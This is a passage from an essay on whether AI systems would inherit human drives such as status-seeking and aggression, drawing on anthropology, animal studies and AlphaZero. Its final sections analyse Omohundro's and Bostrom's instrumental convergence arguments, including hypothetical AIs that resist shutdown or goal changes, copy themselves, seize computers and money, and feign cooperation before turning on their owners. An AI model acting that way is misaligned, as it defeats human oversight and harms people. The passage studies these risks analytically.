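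I think a bigger problem is that these studies measure status and not the *desire* for it. A strong hunter might have more children because he is healthy, whether or not he cares what anyone thinks of him. Research on the Tsimane, who live in the Bolivian Amazon, partly shows how rank itself might help. *Why Do Men Seek Status?* (2011) found that men likely to win a fight and men with influence in the community both had more children within marriage for their age, and that fewer of the influential men's children died. Both kinds of men got support from allies and deference from competitors. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, other people did not give high-status men more food than their peers. Prestigious men, unlike merely dominant ones, married women who started having children younger, and this seemed to be the strongest route from status to having more children.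 Wealth may not be necessary either, since *Polygyny without wealth* found that among the BaYaka of central Africa, men with more than one wife had more living children, and a man's popularity in a gift-giving game predicted whether he had more than one wife.

The evidence on fighting is more mixed. Yanomamö warriors had more surviving children than other Yanomamö men, but Waorani warriors had no such advantage, although the two Amazonian peoples grow food in similar ways and have similar politics. Lidborg et al. found in *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* that, across many societies, strength and muscularity were the only typically masculine traits that consistently predicted men's mating and reproduction. This could reflect a history of fighting, but also one of hunting and heavy work. Lidborg et al. repeat earlier researchers' warning that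 a few high-profile studies can make a prediction in this field look better supported than it is.

### Do people want respect for its own sake?

In a large review, *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) defined status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that a person receives from others. They argued that a motive is fundamental only if it affects long-term well-being, drives many kinds of behaviour, makes people want something for its own sake, and appears across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

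Much of the evidence that people desire status is impressive. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, those who felt respected were happier in every region. A study that followed business students into their first jobs found that their well-being rose and fell with their standing. Seven in ten of 1,500 office workers said they would forgo a pay rise for a grander job title. The desire also seems competitive. In an experiment with 226 participants, *Striving for superiority* found that people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it.

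Anderson and colleagues argued that people want status for its own sake, mainly by ruling out the need to belong as the explanation. In every study that measured both, status still predicted well-being after the researchers controlled for how accepted people felt. This leaves open whether people want respect because it tends to bring money or influence. In one experiment that bears on this question, people in five countries gave up money for applause, which has little further use, though the amount varied by country.

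The review's case for universality is weaker. Anderson and colleagues call the cross-cultural research scant. In one laboratory study, 88% of participants wanted the first or second rank in their group, but in real groups such as workplaces and sports teams, only 55% wanted to be at or near the top. Anderson and colleagues explain that people choose a lower rank when they think the group expects it of them. They may be right, but if people who want status sometimes choose a lower rank, it is hard to test whether everyone wants it.

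Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that even a universal motive need not be an adaptation. Every human society has differences of status, and people with high status get attention, influence and better access to scarce goods. People everywhere might therefore learn to want status for these benefits. The review establishes that the motive is widespread and strong, but not whether it is learned in this way or evolved.

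The desire for status is also a milder motive than the one machines have in stories. Anderson and colleagues excluded studies of dominance, and noted that few if any scholars have proposed a fundamental need to gain influence through fear. People vary widely in how much they want power, and some actively avoid it. So there is better evidence that people in general want to be admired than that they want to rule.

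### Insults, and how men and women respond

An insult can provoke aggression by threatening a person's status. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a researcher's accomplice bumped into male participants and swore at them. Men from the American South, which has a stronger tradition of defending one's honour, became angrier than men from the North and showed larger rises in testosterone and cortisol, a stress hormone. A study of killings in Detroit found that fatal fights between men most often began with a threat to someone's standing, sometimes over something as small as a turn at a pool table.

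Those two studies included only men. In another, men and women were asked about the last time they had been aggressive, and 48.3% of men and 45.3% of women gave status or reputation as the main reason. The sexes differed more in their methods. Men were far more likely to confront someone directly, and women to use indirect means such as excluding the person from a group.

An evolutionist would expect this pattern if winning fights brought men extra wives but brought women no comparable benefit. Anderson and colleagues offer a social explanation, that people value toughness more in men. Both explanations could be true, since people may value toughness in men partly for evolutionary reasons. But neither study of insults compares the sexes across many cultures, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to local custom.

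### Killing among mammals

Another way to look for an evolutionary history is to compare humans with other mammals. In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) compiled the percentage of deaths caused by members of the same species for 1,024 mammal species and over 600 human populations, going back to the Palaeolithic. They then predicted the human figure from our place in the mammal family tree alone, much as one might guess a stranger's height from her cousins' heights.

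The guess works only if related species resemble each other. A statistic called lambda measures this resemblance, from 0 when relatives are no more alike than unrelated species to 1 when they are as alike as expected from their shared ancestry. For lethal violence it was above 0.60 but clearly below 1, so ancestry matters, but closely related species can still differ greatly, as chimpanzees and bonobos do.

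The average for all mammals was 0.30% of deaths. The prediction for humans was 2%, nearly seven times as high, because primates are a violent group of mammals and because social and territorial species kill more. Rates in prehistoric bands and tribes were close to the prediction. Rates in most later periods were well above it, but they fell sharply in the modern era and are now below 2% in societies with a state.

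Gómez and colleagues conclude that humans inherited a propensity for violence which culture can raise or lower. The influence of culture is hard to dispute, but the claim about inheritance needs more care because the measure combines infanticide, cannibalism, war, murder and execution, which need not share a motive. Two species could have the same death rate for different reasons, so a match at 2% is evidence of how often our ancestors killed but only weak evidence of what they felt when they did. The human figures also vary a great deal within each period, and many rely on skeletons, which don't show every fatal wound.

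### Hot and cold aggression

Wrangham distinguishes two kinds of aggression that a count of deaths does not separate. Reactive aggression is an emotional response to a threat or provocation, like a punch thrown after an insult. *Honor in the Wild* quotes his definition of proactive aggression as "the purposeful attack with an external or internal reward as a goal". An ambush is one example. Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that the two use different wiring between the same brain regions, so selection can change one without the other.

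According to Wrangham (2017), in *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, humans have a high propensity for proactive aggression, as chimpanzees do and bonobos don't. Our propensity for reactive aggression is low, which is more like that of bonobos. Fights within human groups are 100 to 1,000 times rarer than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos. On his view, people who call humans naturally violent and people who call them naturally gentle are each partly right.

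Wrangham's 2019 explanation is that our ancestors domesticated themselves. We have shorter faces, smaller teeth and less difference between the sexes than earlier human species, and domesticated animals differ from their wild relatives in the same ways. The earliest known fossils of our own species, about 315,000 years old, already show some of these changes. In most primates that live in groups with several males, a male reaches the top by beating the others one at a time. Once people had enough language to conspire, weaker men could agree to kill such a bully together, at little risk to themselves. Over many generations, the men with the worst tempers would have left fewer children. Wrangham acknowledges that the timing of language is speculative and that the idea is hard to test. He prefers it to the theory that women chose gentler mates, because a violent male could have ignored their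 choice.

If he is right, evolution gave us less hot temper than our ancestors had, and cold planning was how it happened.

Arguments about inherited drives apply best to reactive aggression, in which an angry person wants to hit back whether or not it does any good. Planned aggression is a means to an end, so anyone with a suitable goal and no objection to violence could have a reason for it. Much planned human aggression does serve inherited goals, such as rank or revenge, and a mind without those goals would have fewer reasons for it. But a machine's lack of anger wouldn't rule out a planned attack.

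Some researchers dispute the division. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* notes that one person can show both types, and *Maladaptive Aggression* notes that a single act may be too complicated to assign to one type. A man insulted on Monday may, out of anger, spend the week calmly planning revenge for Friday. For the question about machines, it is better to classify motives than acts, and to ask whether the man would still want revenge if he knew he would gain nothing from it.

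### Foragers who put down bullies

Some of the best-known evidence against a natural human hierarchy comes from mobile hunter-gatherers. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm, whose work Wrangham draws on, described societies with no dominant male, because the majority unites against any man who tries to become one. If milder measures fail, the men of the group may kill him. Boehm called this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy.

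This is good evidence that human groups can live without a chief. It is weaker evidence that people lack the desire to be one, because a group with no would-be chiefs would have no one to suppress. It also suggests another widespread motive, a dislike of being dominated. Equality of power does not abolish prestige, since von Rueden and Jaeggi found that foragers with higher standing still tended to have more children. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025), in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, describe how ordinary people restrain the powerful as an underexplored question, and gathered data on status from 496 people in four Colombian communities to study it.

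Critics also point to how much violence varies between societies. Variation alone does not refute the evolutionary account, since the hawk–dove game predicts that behaviour will change with the stakes. But if high rates of violence confirm the theory and low rates show that it is flexible, no rate could count against it. Critics of evolutionary psychology have long objected to such explanations, which fit a story about the ancestral past to whatever people do now.

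The remedy is to predict *when* people will be violent and accept the result. Such predictions can fail. Crowding leads to more killing in many mammals, but Gómez and colleagues found that human populations were less dense in the most violent periods than in the peaceful modern ones. They suggest that peace allowed populations to grow, which is plausible, but they proposed this after seeing the data. The failure of the forager objection is stronger evidence, because von Rueden and Jaeggi stated what they would expect to see if the objection were true before they checked.

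Other objections are harder to answer. Nobody can measure how many children a status-seeking man had 200,000 years ago, and a link between rank and number of children today can't show that the desire for rank evolved because it led to more children. None of this work directly tests Yudkowsky's structural claim, either. Anderson and colleagues show that people watch for slights, manage their reputations and react strongly to disrespect. This looks like the coordinated machinery he had in mind, but someone who had learned over a lifetime that respect brings benefits might behave the same way.

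### How much history the argument needs

Yudkowsky's argument can withstand most of these doubts. Aggression could be changeable, stronger in some people than in others and influenced by culture, as long as these motives have a particular history that a machine would not automatically share. An evolved temper meets that condition, and so does a code of honour that southern boys learn from their fathers, because a machine would lack that code too if nobody taught it.

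But how easily a designed mind could come to want status depends on where the human desire for it comes from. If natural selection built the desire over a long period, a machine could acquire it only from something that copied or repeated the results of that selection. If people learn the desire because every society rewards rank, then a machine that learns from rewards, and lives among others who compete for them, might learn it too. And if the desire passes from person to person through culture, a machine could pick it up from human writing. So denying that status-seeking is an adaptation makes it easier to see how a machine might come to want status, though it doesn't show that every intelligent mind must want it.

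## Can intelligence exist without these drives?

Yudkowsky's argument also requires that a mind could be intelligent without human drives, wherever those drives come from. One way to check this is to study animals, because breeders and experimenters can change how aggressive an animal is and see what happens to the rest of its behaviour.

### Breeding foxes for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness. He started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most from a fur farm in Estonia. As Trut (1999) explained in *Early Canid Domestication*, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand once a month while trying to stroke it. In later years the experimenters bred only 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. The keepers didn't train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that any change in temperament would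 come from their genes.

By the sixth generation, some fox pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. This "elite" made up 2% of that generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut put its share at 18% in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations.

Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes later experiments, from 2005, in which the anthropologist Brian Hare and his colleagues tested whether tame foxes could read human gestures. A person hid food in one of two bowls, then pointed and looked at the right one. Eleven tame fox pups did as well as eleven dog puppies. Without the gesture, the foxes couldn't reliably find the food. Ordinary farm foxes also did better than chance, but the tame ones followed the gesture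 more often, although nobody had bred them for this skill.

Hare proposes that the foxes already had the skill, but fear had kept them from using it with people. Another of his tests fits this explanation. When a person touched one of two toys, tame foxes tended to choose the same toy and ordinary foxes didn't. When an object moved the toy instead, the two groups made similar choices. The tame foxes seem to have gained an interest in people rather than general cleverness. These experiments cover only a narrow social skill, but losing their aggression towards people didn't make the foxes worse at it.

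Belyaev began his experiment with farm-bred foxes, although the popular story says he turned wild foxes into pets within ten generations. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) traced his animals to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes in captivity since the late 1800s and some of the foxes were already unusually friendly. Belyaev was therefore selecting among existing differences, which helps explain the speed of the change. However, Kukekova (2012) notes that after more than a century of captive breeding, most farm foxes that had not been selected for behaviour still responded to people with fear and aggression.

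Lord and colleagues mainly dispute the "domestication syndrome", the idea that selecting for tameness also brings floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* replies that their criteria exclude traits that nearly all domestic animals share. The outcome matters little here, because Lord and colleagues and the fox experiment's defenders agree that the tame foxes behave differently for genetic reasons.

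Studies of brain size in animals bred for tameness give no consistent answer. *Neuromorphological changes following selection for tameness* (2021) compared 30 male foxes and found no loss of brain volume in the tame line. Both the tame foxes and a line bred for aggression had more grey matter than ordinary farm foxes. But Agnvall, Bélteky and Jensen (2017), in *Brain size is reduced by selection for tameness in Red Junglefowl*, studied the ancestors of chickens and found that after five generations the fearful birds had heavier brains than the tame ones, even allowing for body weight. Brain weight is a poor guide to intelligence within a species, so neither result is strong evidence about whether tameness affects intelligence.

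The tame foxes could still be aggressive. Trut saw tame pups snarl fiercely at one another as they competed for a person's attention. According to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion on fur farming, domestic animals differ only marginally from their ancestors in cognitive ability, and domestication usually changes how easily a behaviour is triggered rather than the behaviour itself. Farm pigs, for example, are less wary than wild ones but still want to build nests. The fox experiment therefore shows that breeders can greatly reduce one kind of aggression in an animal that stays clever, but it did not produce a clever animal with no aggression.

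### Switching an attack on and off

In 2011, Lin, Boyle and colleagues showed in *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus* that activating a small region of the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, can make male mice attack. They used a virus to make neurons there sensitive to light, then switched them on through an optical fibre. Male mice rarely attack females or castrated males, but with the light on, 11 of 16 did so within four or five seconds. Two of eight attacked an inflated glove, and six of eight attacked it when it moved. A mouse alone in its cage mostly carried on as before, so the light did not simply trigger the movements of fighting.

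When Lin and colleagues instead silenced neurons in this region, the mice waited longer to attack and fought for less time, and a quarter of them started no fights. Their coordination was unchanged and they still mounted females. Their aggression had returned eight days after they received the drug that silenced the neurons. Stimulating neighbouring parts of the hypothalamus did not cause attacks, and in some places made the mice freeze or flee. A later review, *Aggression Unleashed*, describes the region as a key regulator of both fighting between males and seeking out fights.

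The mouse experiments support Yudkowsky's structural claim more directly than studies of human status could. Aggression in mice depends on specialised parts of the brain, and an experimenter can turn it up or down while other abilities keep working. But the experiments did not test whether the mice could still learn or solve problems, and an attack circuit in mice is no evidence of a similar circuit for wanting rank. Silencing an attack circuit in a person would also not necessarily stop a planned attack.

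### How peaceful are bonobos?

Chimpanzees and bonobos are our closest living relatives, and nobody has shown that either is clearly more intelligent. Chimpanzees have a reputation for violence and bonobos for peace. If those reputations are accurate, the two species would illustrate that aggression and intelligence vary separately. A common theory is that bonobos domesticated themselves because plentiful food in their forests let females stay together and resist aggressive males, so gentler males had more young.

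Recent counts complicate this. *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) compared males of the two species. Science Friday reports that the bonobos had 2.8 times as many aggressive interactions as the chimpanzees, and 3 times as many physical ones. Mouginot was so surprised that she checked the attacks one by one for duplicates, according to National Geographic's *Peace-loving bonobos are more aggressive than we thought*. In both species, the more aggressive males mated more. But the study covered only 12 male bonobos at one site and 15 male chimpanzees at another, and a comparison at two other sites had found more physical aggression among the chimpanzees.

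Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, therefore compared many groups under similar conditions. Their observers recorded 3,243 aggressive acts by 101 chimpanzees and 88 bonobos in 22 zoo groups. They found no overall difference between the species, whether they counted all aggression or only physical contact. However, chimpanzee males attacked females more than bonobo males did, and bonobo females attacked males more than chimpanzee females did. Aggression also varied widely between groups of the same species. Two of the three most aggressive groups were bonobos, as were two of the three least aggressive.

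Zoo groups can't fight their neighbours, so the study doesn't cover the most serious violence. Hare, who helped develop the self-domestication theory, told The New York Times (2024) that it needed refinement, but insisted that "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't". Mouginot suggested that male bonobos might fight more often because fighting is less risky for them. Male chimpanzees form more coalitions, so a male that starts a fight with one may face several opponents.

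Wrangham likened people to bonobos because, in his view, both have little reactive aggression. The new counts make that doubtful for bonobos. Chimpanzees and bonobos still differ in whether they kill and in which sex dominates, and no known difference in overall intelligence explains this. But both fight and care about rank, so they show how much the form of a drive can vary between intelligent animals, not that an intelligent animal can lack the drive.

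### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

LeCun and Zador's Scientific American article draws its evidence from other species, including female Asian elephants, which live without clear hierarchies. Female African savannah elephants do have a rank order, in which older animals usually come first. This contrast supports LeCun and Zador's case. Since two similar and highly intelligent species differ in how much rank matters to them, intelligence alone can't determine it.

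The article also claims that female orangutans do not seek dominance, which is too strong. They live mostly apart and seldom fight, but in 2016 Marzec and colleagues described a case from Borneo in which a young female, with a male's help, attacked an older female, who died of her injuries.

LeCun and Zador conclude from such observations in Scientific American that the drive to dominate is "more correlated with testosterone than with intelligence". Male elephants and male chimpanzees fit this claim fairly well, but bonobos fit it badly, because the females often outrank the males despite having less testosterone. The link is weak in humans. A 2020 meta-analysis by Geniole and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.05 between people's usual testosterone level and their aggression, and giving people testosterone did not reliably make them more aggressive. LeCun and Zador's comparison could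 still be correct if the drive to dominate were even more weakly linked to intelligence, but testosterone does not explain much of that drive.

Human studies show no sign that aggression increases with intelligence. Huesmann, Eron and Yarmel followed more than 600 people for 22 years and reported in 1987 that aggressive children tended to do worse intellectually as adults. Early intelligence did not predict how a child's aggression would change after the age of eight. The researchers suggested that aggression interferes with learning, perhaps because an aggressive child has a harder time with teachers and classmates.

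LeCun and Zador also remark that people who seek power are rarely the smartest. Research on leaders is more mixed. A 2004 review by Judge, Colbert and Ilies found a modest positive correlation, about 0.27, between intelligence and leadership, but this covers who leads and who leads well, not who wants to lead. Groups may prefer clever leaders, and clever people may be better at getting what they want, including rank, but neither would mean that intelligence causes people to want power.

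All of these creatures have motives. Evolution is unlikely to produce an intelligent animal that wants nothing, because such an animal would not eat. Comparing species can therefore show that intelligence does not require a particular drive, but it cannot show whether a mind could work without any built-in motives. That depends on what thinking requires.

### Why a busy mind needs interruptions

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, argued in 1967 that a complete theory of thinking had to include something like emotion. He started with a mind that does one thing at a time, has several goals and must sometimes respond quickly to events around it.

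Such a mind needs a way to decide which goal to work on first and when a result is good enough. Without a rule for stopping, it would keep improving the first result and never start the second task. Because unexpected things happen, it also needs a background process that monitors for anything urgent and can interrupt the current task. Otherwise it could miss an emergency, as a man absorbed in a crossword may not notice that the kitchen is on fire. Simon listed three kinds of trigger for these interruptions: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as hunger, and troubling memories. He identified emotion with this kind of interruption.

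A little arithmetic shows how easily the alarm should go off. Suppose that breaking off to check the kitchen costs 1 unit and an unnoticed fire costs 500. If the chance of a fire is *p*, checking pays whenever

500*p* > 1,

which means whenever the chance is above 0.2%. A well-adjusted alarm would therefore be wrong nearly every time it rang at that threshold. Human fear may seem excessive for the same reason.

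Simon argues convincingly that a mind needs a way to interrupt itself, but he leaves open what mechanism should do this. Ordinary computers have had interrupts for decades. When a user presses a key or a disk reports an error, the processor saves its place, handles the event and returns to what it was doing. Yudkowsky's AI with the broken toe dealt with damage in a similar way.

Human emotions interrupt what we are doing, but they also favour a particular response and often supply a goal of their own. Fear is the closest to the interrupt that Simon's theory required, because any agent with something to lose should notice danger quickly, though what it has to lose might be a patient's life and not its own. Anger adds a readiness to attack whoever is responsible. Pride, or shame at an insult, makes sense only for an agent that already cares what others think of it. So a capable general mind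 probably needs to rank its goals and be able to change that ranking quickly, but this doesn't show that it needs anger, let alone pride.

### What happened to Damasio's patients

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio went further and concluded that emotion normally helps people to choose. He studied people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, just above the eyes. One, whom he called Elliot, had tissue there removed along with a brain tumour. Elliot still scored well on intelligence tests and could discuss his affairs sensibly, but he could no longer manage his time, lost his job, and put his savings into ventures that failed. He described these misfortunes with little feeling. Damasio proposed that bad outcomes leave behind bodily reactions, which he called somatic markers, and that the faint unease they produce about an option steers us away from it before we have finished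 reasoning.

His colleague Antoine Bechara led the design of a card game, the Iowa gambling task, to test this. Players choose 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry penalties that add up to $1,250 over ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card, with penalties of $250 over ten cards.

| Deck type | Winnings from ten cards | Penalties | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pay | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
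| Low pay | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players usually started with the high-paying decks and moved to the others. Patients with damage like Elliot's kept returning to the losing decks. Healthy players, but not the patients, also began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck. Bechara and colleagues reported in 1997 that healthy players started making good choices before they could explain them, which suggested that the body's reaction came before the reasoning.

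Later work weakened this interpretation. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully during the game and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so their choices don't show that an unconscious bodily signal was guiding them. In the original game the bad decks start with a run of wins, so a player has to unlearn a good first impression. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah moved some of the losses to the beginning, and patients with this kind of damage then did about as well as healthy people. The patients may have done badly before because they had trouble changing their minds, not because they couldn't feel the risk.

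Whatever the card game measures, Elliot's troubles in daily life were real, and they suggest that a person can reason well in a test and still be unable to run his life. But they are evidence about a human brain that has lost a part, and a machine built differently may not need that part, just as an electric car doesn't need a fuel pump. The patients show that choosing requires some way of valuing options and updating those values when things go wrong. Brains seem to use feelings for much of this. A machine might instead use the step values from Yudkowsky's goal system, where an option loses value as soon as its chance of success falls.

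### Does a machine need a body to look after?

In 2019 Damasio and Kingson Man proposed that machines should have something of their own to protect. Living things must keep their temperature, water and energy within narrow limits to survive, a process called homeostasis. Man and Damasio suggested building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could be damaged, detect the damage and act to keep itself in working order. Events would then matter to the robot because they were good or bad for it. They hoped that such a machine might eventually have something like feelings, and that it would cope better with unfamiliar situations than machines that only follow goals given to them.

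This would be a self-centred goal system built on purpose, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. Man and Damasio offered it as a research proposal, not a finding, so the evidence for it is mostly that every mind we know of has a body to maintain. That is some evidence, but all those minds also evolved, and a creature that ignored its body would have left no descendants whether or not it could think. Keeping a quantity in balance is also not enough to make anything matter to a device, as a thermostat shows. Man and Damasio's best point is that a machine with no needs has to get its goals from somebody, and may handle badly any situation that its designer didn't foresee.

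### AlphaZero, a strong player with one goal

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, without any record of human play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how the program started with the rules and random moves and reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours. It also beat a champion program in each of the three games.

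Its neural network takes a position and produces two things, a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result. A search uses both to look ahead and pick a move. AlphaZero then plays a whole game against itself, and training adjusts the network to reduce an error, which leaving aside a technical term is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*.

Here *z* is the actual result (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the forecast. If the network forecast 0.6 and lost, the first part of the error is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. Had it forecast −0.9, that part would be only 0.01. The second part moves the network's move probabilities *p* closer to the proportions π produced by the search, which looks further ahead. Better forecasts improve the search, which then produces better training data for the next round.

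The formula has no term for fear of losing or pride in winning. A bad position lowers the expected result, and the program searches for moves that raise it. Chess players have called some of AlphaZero's attacks aggressive, but the word describes only the moves. The program gives up or captures a piece according to how that changes the expected result. So a machine can plan many moves ahead, correct its mistakes and beat every human at a difficult game with no motive beyond the score.

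That disproves the claim that all skilled planning needs human-like drives, but it is much weaker evidence about general intelligence. *General* in the 2017 title refers to the learning method, which worked for three games. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go well. The games also lack the conditions that Simon thought made emotion necessary. Each has a single goal that never changes, exact rules for looking ahead, and a clear result. Nothing outside the board can require AlphaZero's attention, and it never has to decide whether a game is worth finishing.

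Researchers have since tried to extend this way of learning beyond games. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI was nearing the limits of what it could learn from human data. They expected future agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own actions and the consequences. Rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as a person's resting heart rate or an exam result, rather than from a human judge's opinion of a proposed action. Users could still influence which measurements counted. In early 2026 Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that would pursue this approach.

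Some systems already learn parts of their reasoning in this way. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that its model R1-Zero had learned to work through mathematical problems from rewards for correct answers, without first studying worked examples that people had prepared for it. Later that year, the *Absolute Zero* project had a model set and solve its own programming puzzles, with a computer checking the answers. But both projects started with language models that had already learned from vast amounts of human writing, so they avoided human data in only one stage of training, whereas AlphaZero used none at all. If such a model acts offended or wants to win, we can't tell from its training whether intelligence requires these traits or the model picked them up from the text.

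## Would a capable agent seek survival and resources without an instinct for them?

AlphaZero plays chess without fear of losing, but it can only choose moves. If a program with the same single goal, winning at chess, had a body, an internet connection and the ability to plan in the physical world, it would still have no instincts. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro nevertheless predicted that such a machine would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, and would "behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

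A mind could lack every inherited drive and still have reasons to do much of what those drives make people do. This is the main argument against taking comfort in Yudkowsky's claim.

### A robot that values only chess

Omohundro counted a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether engineers build it from neural networks or logical rules. The chess robot's other tendencies then follow from what would help it play chess.

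The first is self-improvement. A more efficient algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so it has a reason to rewrite its code. A careless change could spoil those games, so the robot also has a reason to study its own workings first. Omohundro doubted that engineers could prevent the robot from improving itself. If they gave it a kind of nausea at altering its code, it might build a second machine to run the altered version.

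Suppose the owners also want the robot to play checkers. It resists the change because playing checkers would leave less time for chess, which is its present goal. Yudkowsky's AI reasoned in the same way about weakening its wish to help people. Omohundro allowed some odd exceptions besides Shulman's example of a deliberately adopted desire for revenge. A robot might delete part of a goal that took up a lot of memory and would probably never matter. A system that valued only the time its stored goal was set to zero would set that goal to zero.

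An agent also doesn't need to be alive or feel fear to protect itself. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the argument that if you want to play good chess, and you can't play while you are off, you should try to stay on. In an article posted by Self-Aware Systems, the company he ran, he added that if a robot's owner kept trying to unplug it, the robot would start looking for a way to stop the owner permanently.

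The last of these tendencies is to acquire resources. More computing power means better chess, so a robot that learns about the internet has a reason to break into other people's computers. It may copy itself so that the copies can play too. Money buys chess books and electricity, and one way to get money is to rob people at cash machines. The robot gives no weight to the victims' losses because it values nothing except chess.

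These inferences show that the robot has *a reason* to do each thing, not that it will. Other considerations may outweigh that reason, and sometimes the robot has more reason to do the opposite. Suppose the owner wants to switch the robot off overnight to replace a worn motor. The robot would miss 10 games tonight but would last for another 200. If it trusts the owner, it should let itself be switched off. A person, who has a survival instinct, may still dread the anaesthetic after choosing to have an operation.

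### A drive that nobody feels

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses "drives" for tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The robot can have these tendencies without feeling an urge or inheriting them. In the later article, Omohundro described the drives as economic, meaning that a system can ignore them but then gets less of what it values.

Some critics objected that he was anthropomorphising, or that his argument applied only to evolved systems. The first objection fails because none of his inferences depends on what a human would feel in the robot's place. He answered the second by saying that the same drives appear in anything that tries to accomplish something, including committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. These examples give him little support, because bacteria and hives are products of natural selection, and companies and committees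 consist of people, who bring their own motives. A company may fight a law that would close it because its goal is profit, or because its managers like their jobs. Showing that the behaviour can arise without evolution requires an example that includes nothing evolved.

Nick Bostrom thought the word "drive" was unhelpful because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that most people in modern societies have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

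### Bostrom's list

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that achieving certain instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations. These instrumental goals are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He listed five:

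- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal;
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping its present final goals, because a future self with other goals would work for something else;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning and information lead to better decisions;
- technological perfection, because better tools get more out of the same materials;
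- resource acquisition, because most projects need matter, energy and time.

The words "likely" and "many" leave room for exceptions, and Bostrom gave several. An agent with a reliable expert to consult may not need to become cleverer. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. An agent that arrives after its competitors have taken all the resources may have nothing left to acquire.

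He also thought that keeping one's goals was in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself exactly may have no reason to protect any one copy, whereas few people would accept death because they had an identical twin. If two identical chess robots share a power supply that can run only one of them well, neither has a chess-based reason to object to being the one that shuts down.

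Omohundro concluded that self-improving systems would try to eliminate all inconsistencies in their preferences, unless doing so took too many resources. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $100 for each move to a city it prefers. After three moves it is back where it started and has lost $300. Bostrom replied that an agent might leave some of these inconsistencies alone if it had no reason to expect anyone to exploit them.

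In 2001, Yudkowsky would have accepted much of this. His seed AI already protected its goals and its fast code for instrumental reasons, and he didn't think such reasoning was always harmless, as his example of a traffic controller that ran over pedestrians shows. He denied only that an AI would come to value its own welfare for its own sake, or resent people, merely because self-improvement was useful to it. His early work and the later arguments agree that the same means can be useful for many different goals. Neither settles how strongly those means would influence a real system, or how much harm would follow.

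### What differs when nobody is angry

An instrumental goal can lead to the same act as an inherited drive, but the two have different effects when circumstances change. The table compares a man's anger at an insult with the chess robot's resistance to being turned off.

| | Inherited drive: anger at an insult | Instrumental goal: staying on to play chess |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A cue, such as a sneer | A forecast that there will be less chess |
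| Does it stop when it no longer pays? | Often not | Yes, once the robot recognises this |
| Does it bring resentment or display? | Usually | Only if a display would be a useful tactic |
| What would remove it? | A change in the person's temperament | A change in the robot's goal, its beliefs or the payoffs |

The second row is reassuring for anyone dealing with the robot, because it will drop a fight that gains it nothing. The third is less reassuring. An angry man's face gives his neighbours some warning, but a robot that has concluded it should disable its owner has no reason to give any. Bostrom described an agent whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as that produced more digits, then turn on them when it expected to do better without them, so years of good behaviour would be poor evidence that it cared about anyone.

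The chess robot's owner might stop it from resisting shutdown just by convincing it that she will switch it on again tomorrow, whereas Belyaev needed many generations to breed tame foxes. But deleting the robot's goal of staying on wouldn't be enough. If it still values only chess and can still plan, it will work out again that it must stay on to play, just as Yudkowsky's AI rewrote its deleted sorting routine.

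### The coffee robot

In September 2019, LeCun posted his and Zador's Scientific American article on Facebook, and several prominent AI researchers argued about it in the comments. One reader objected that survival and power are useful for almost any goal. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, then restated the point as a toy problem.

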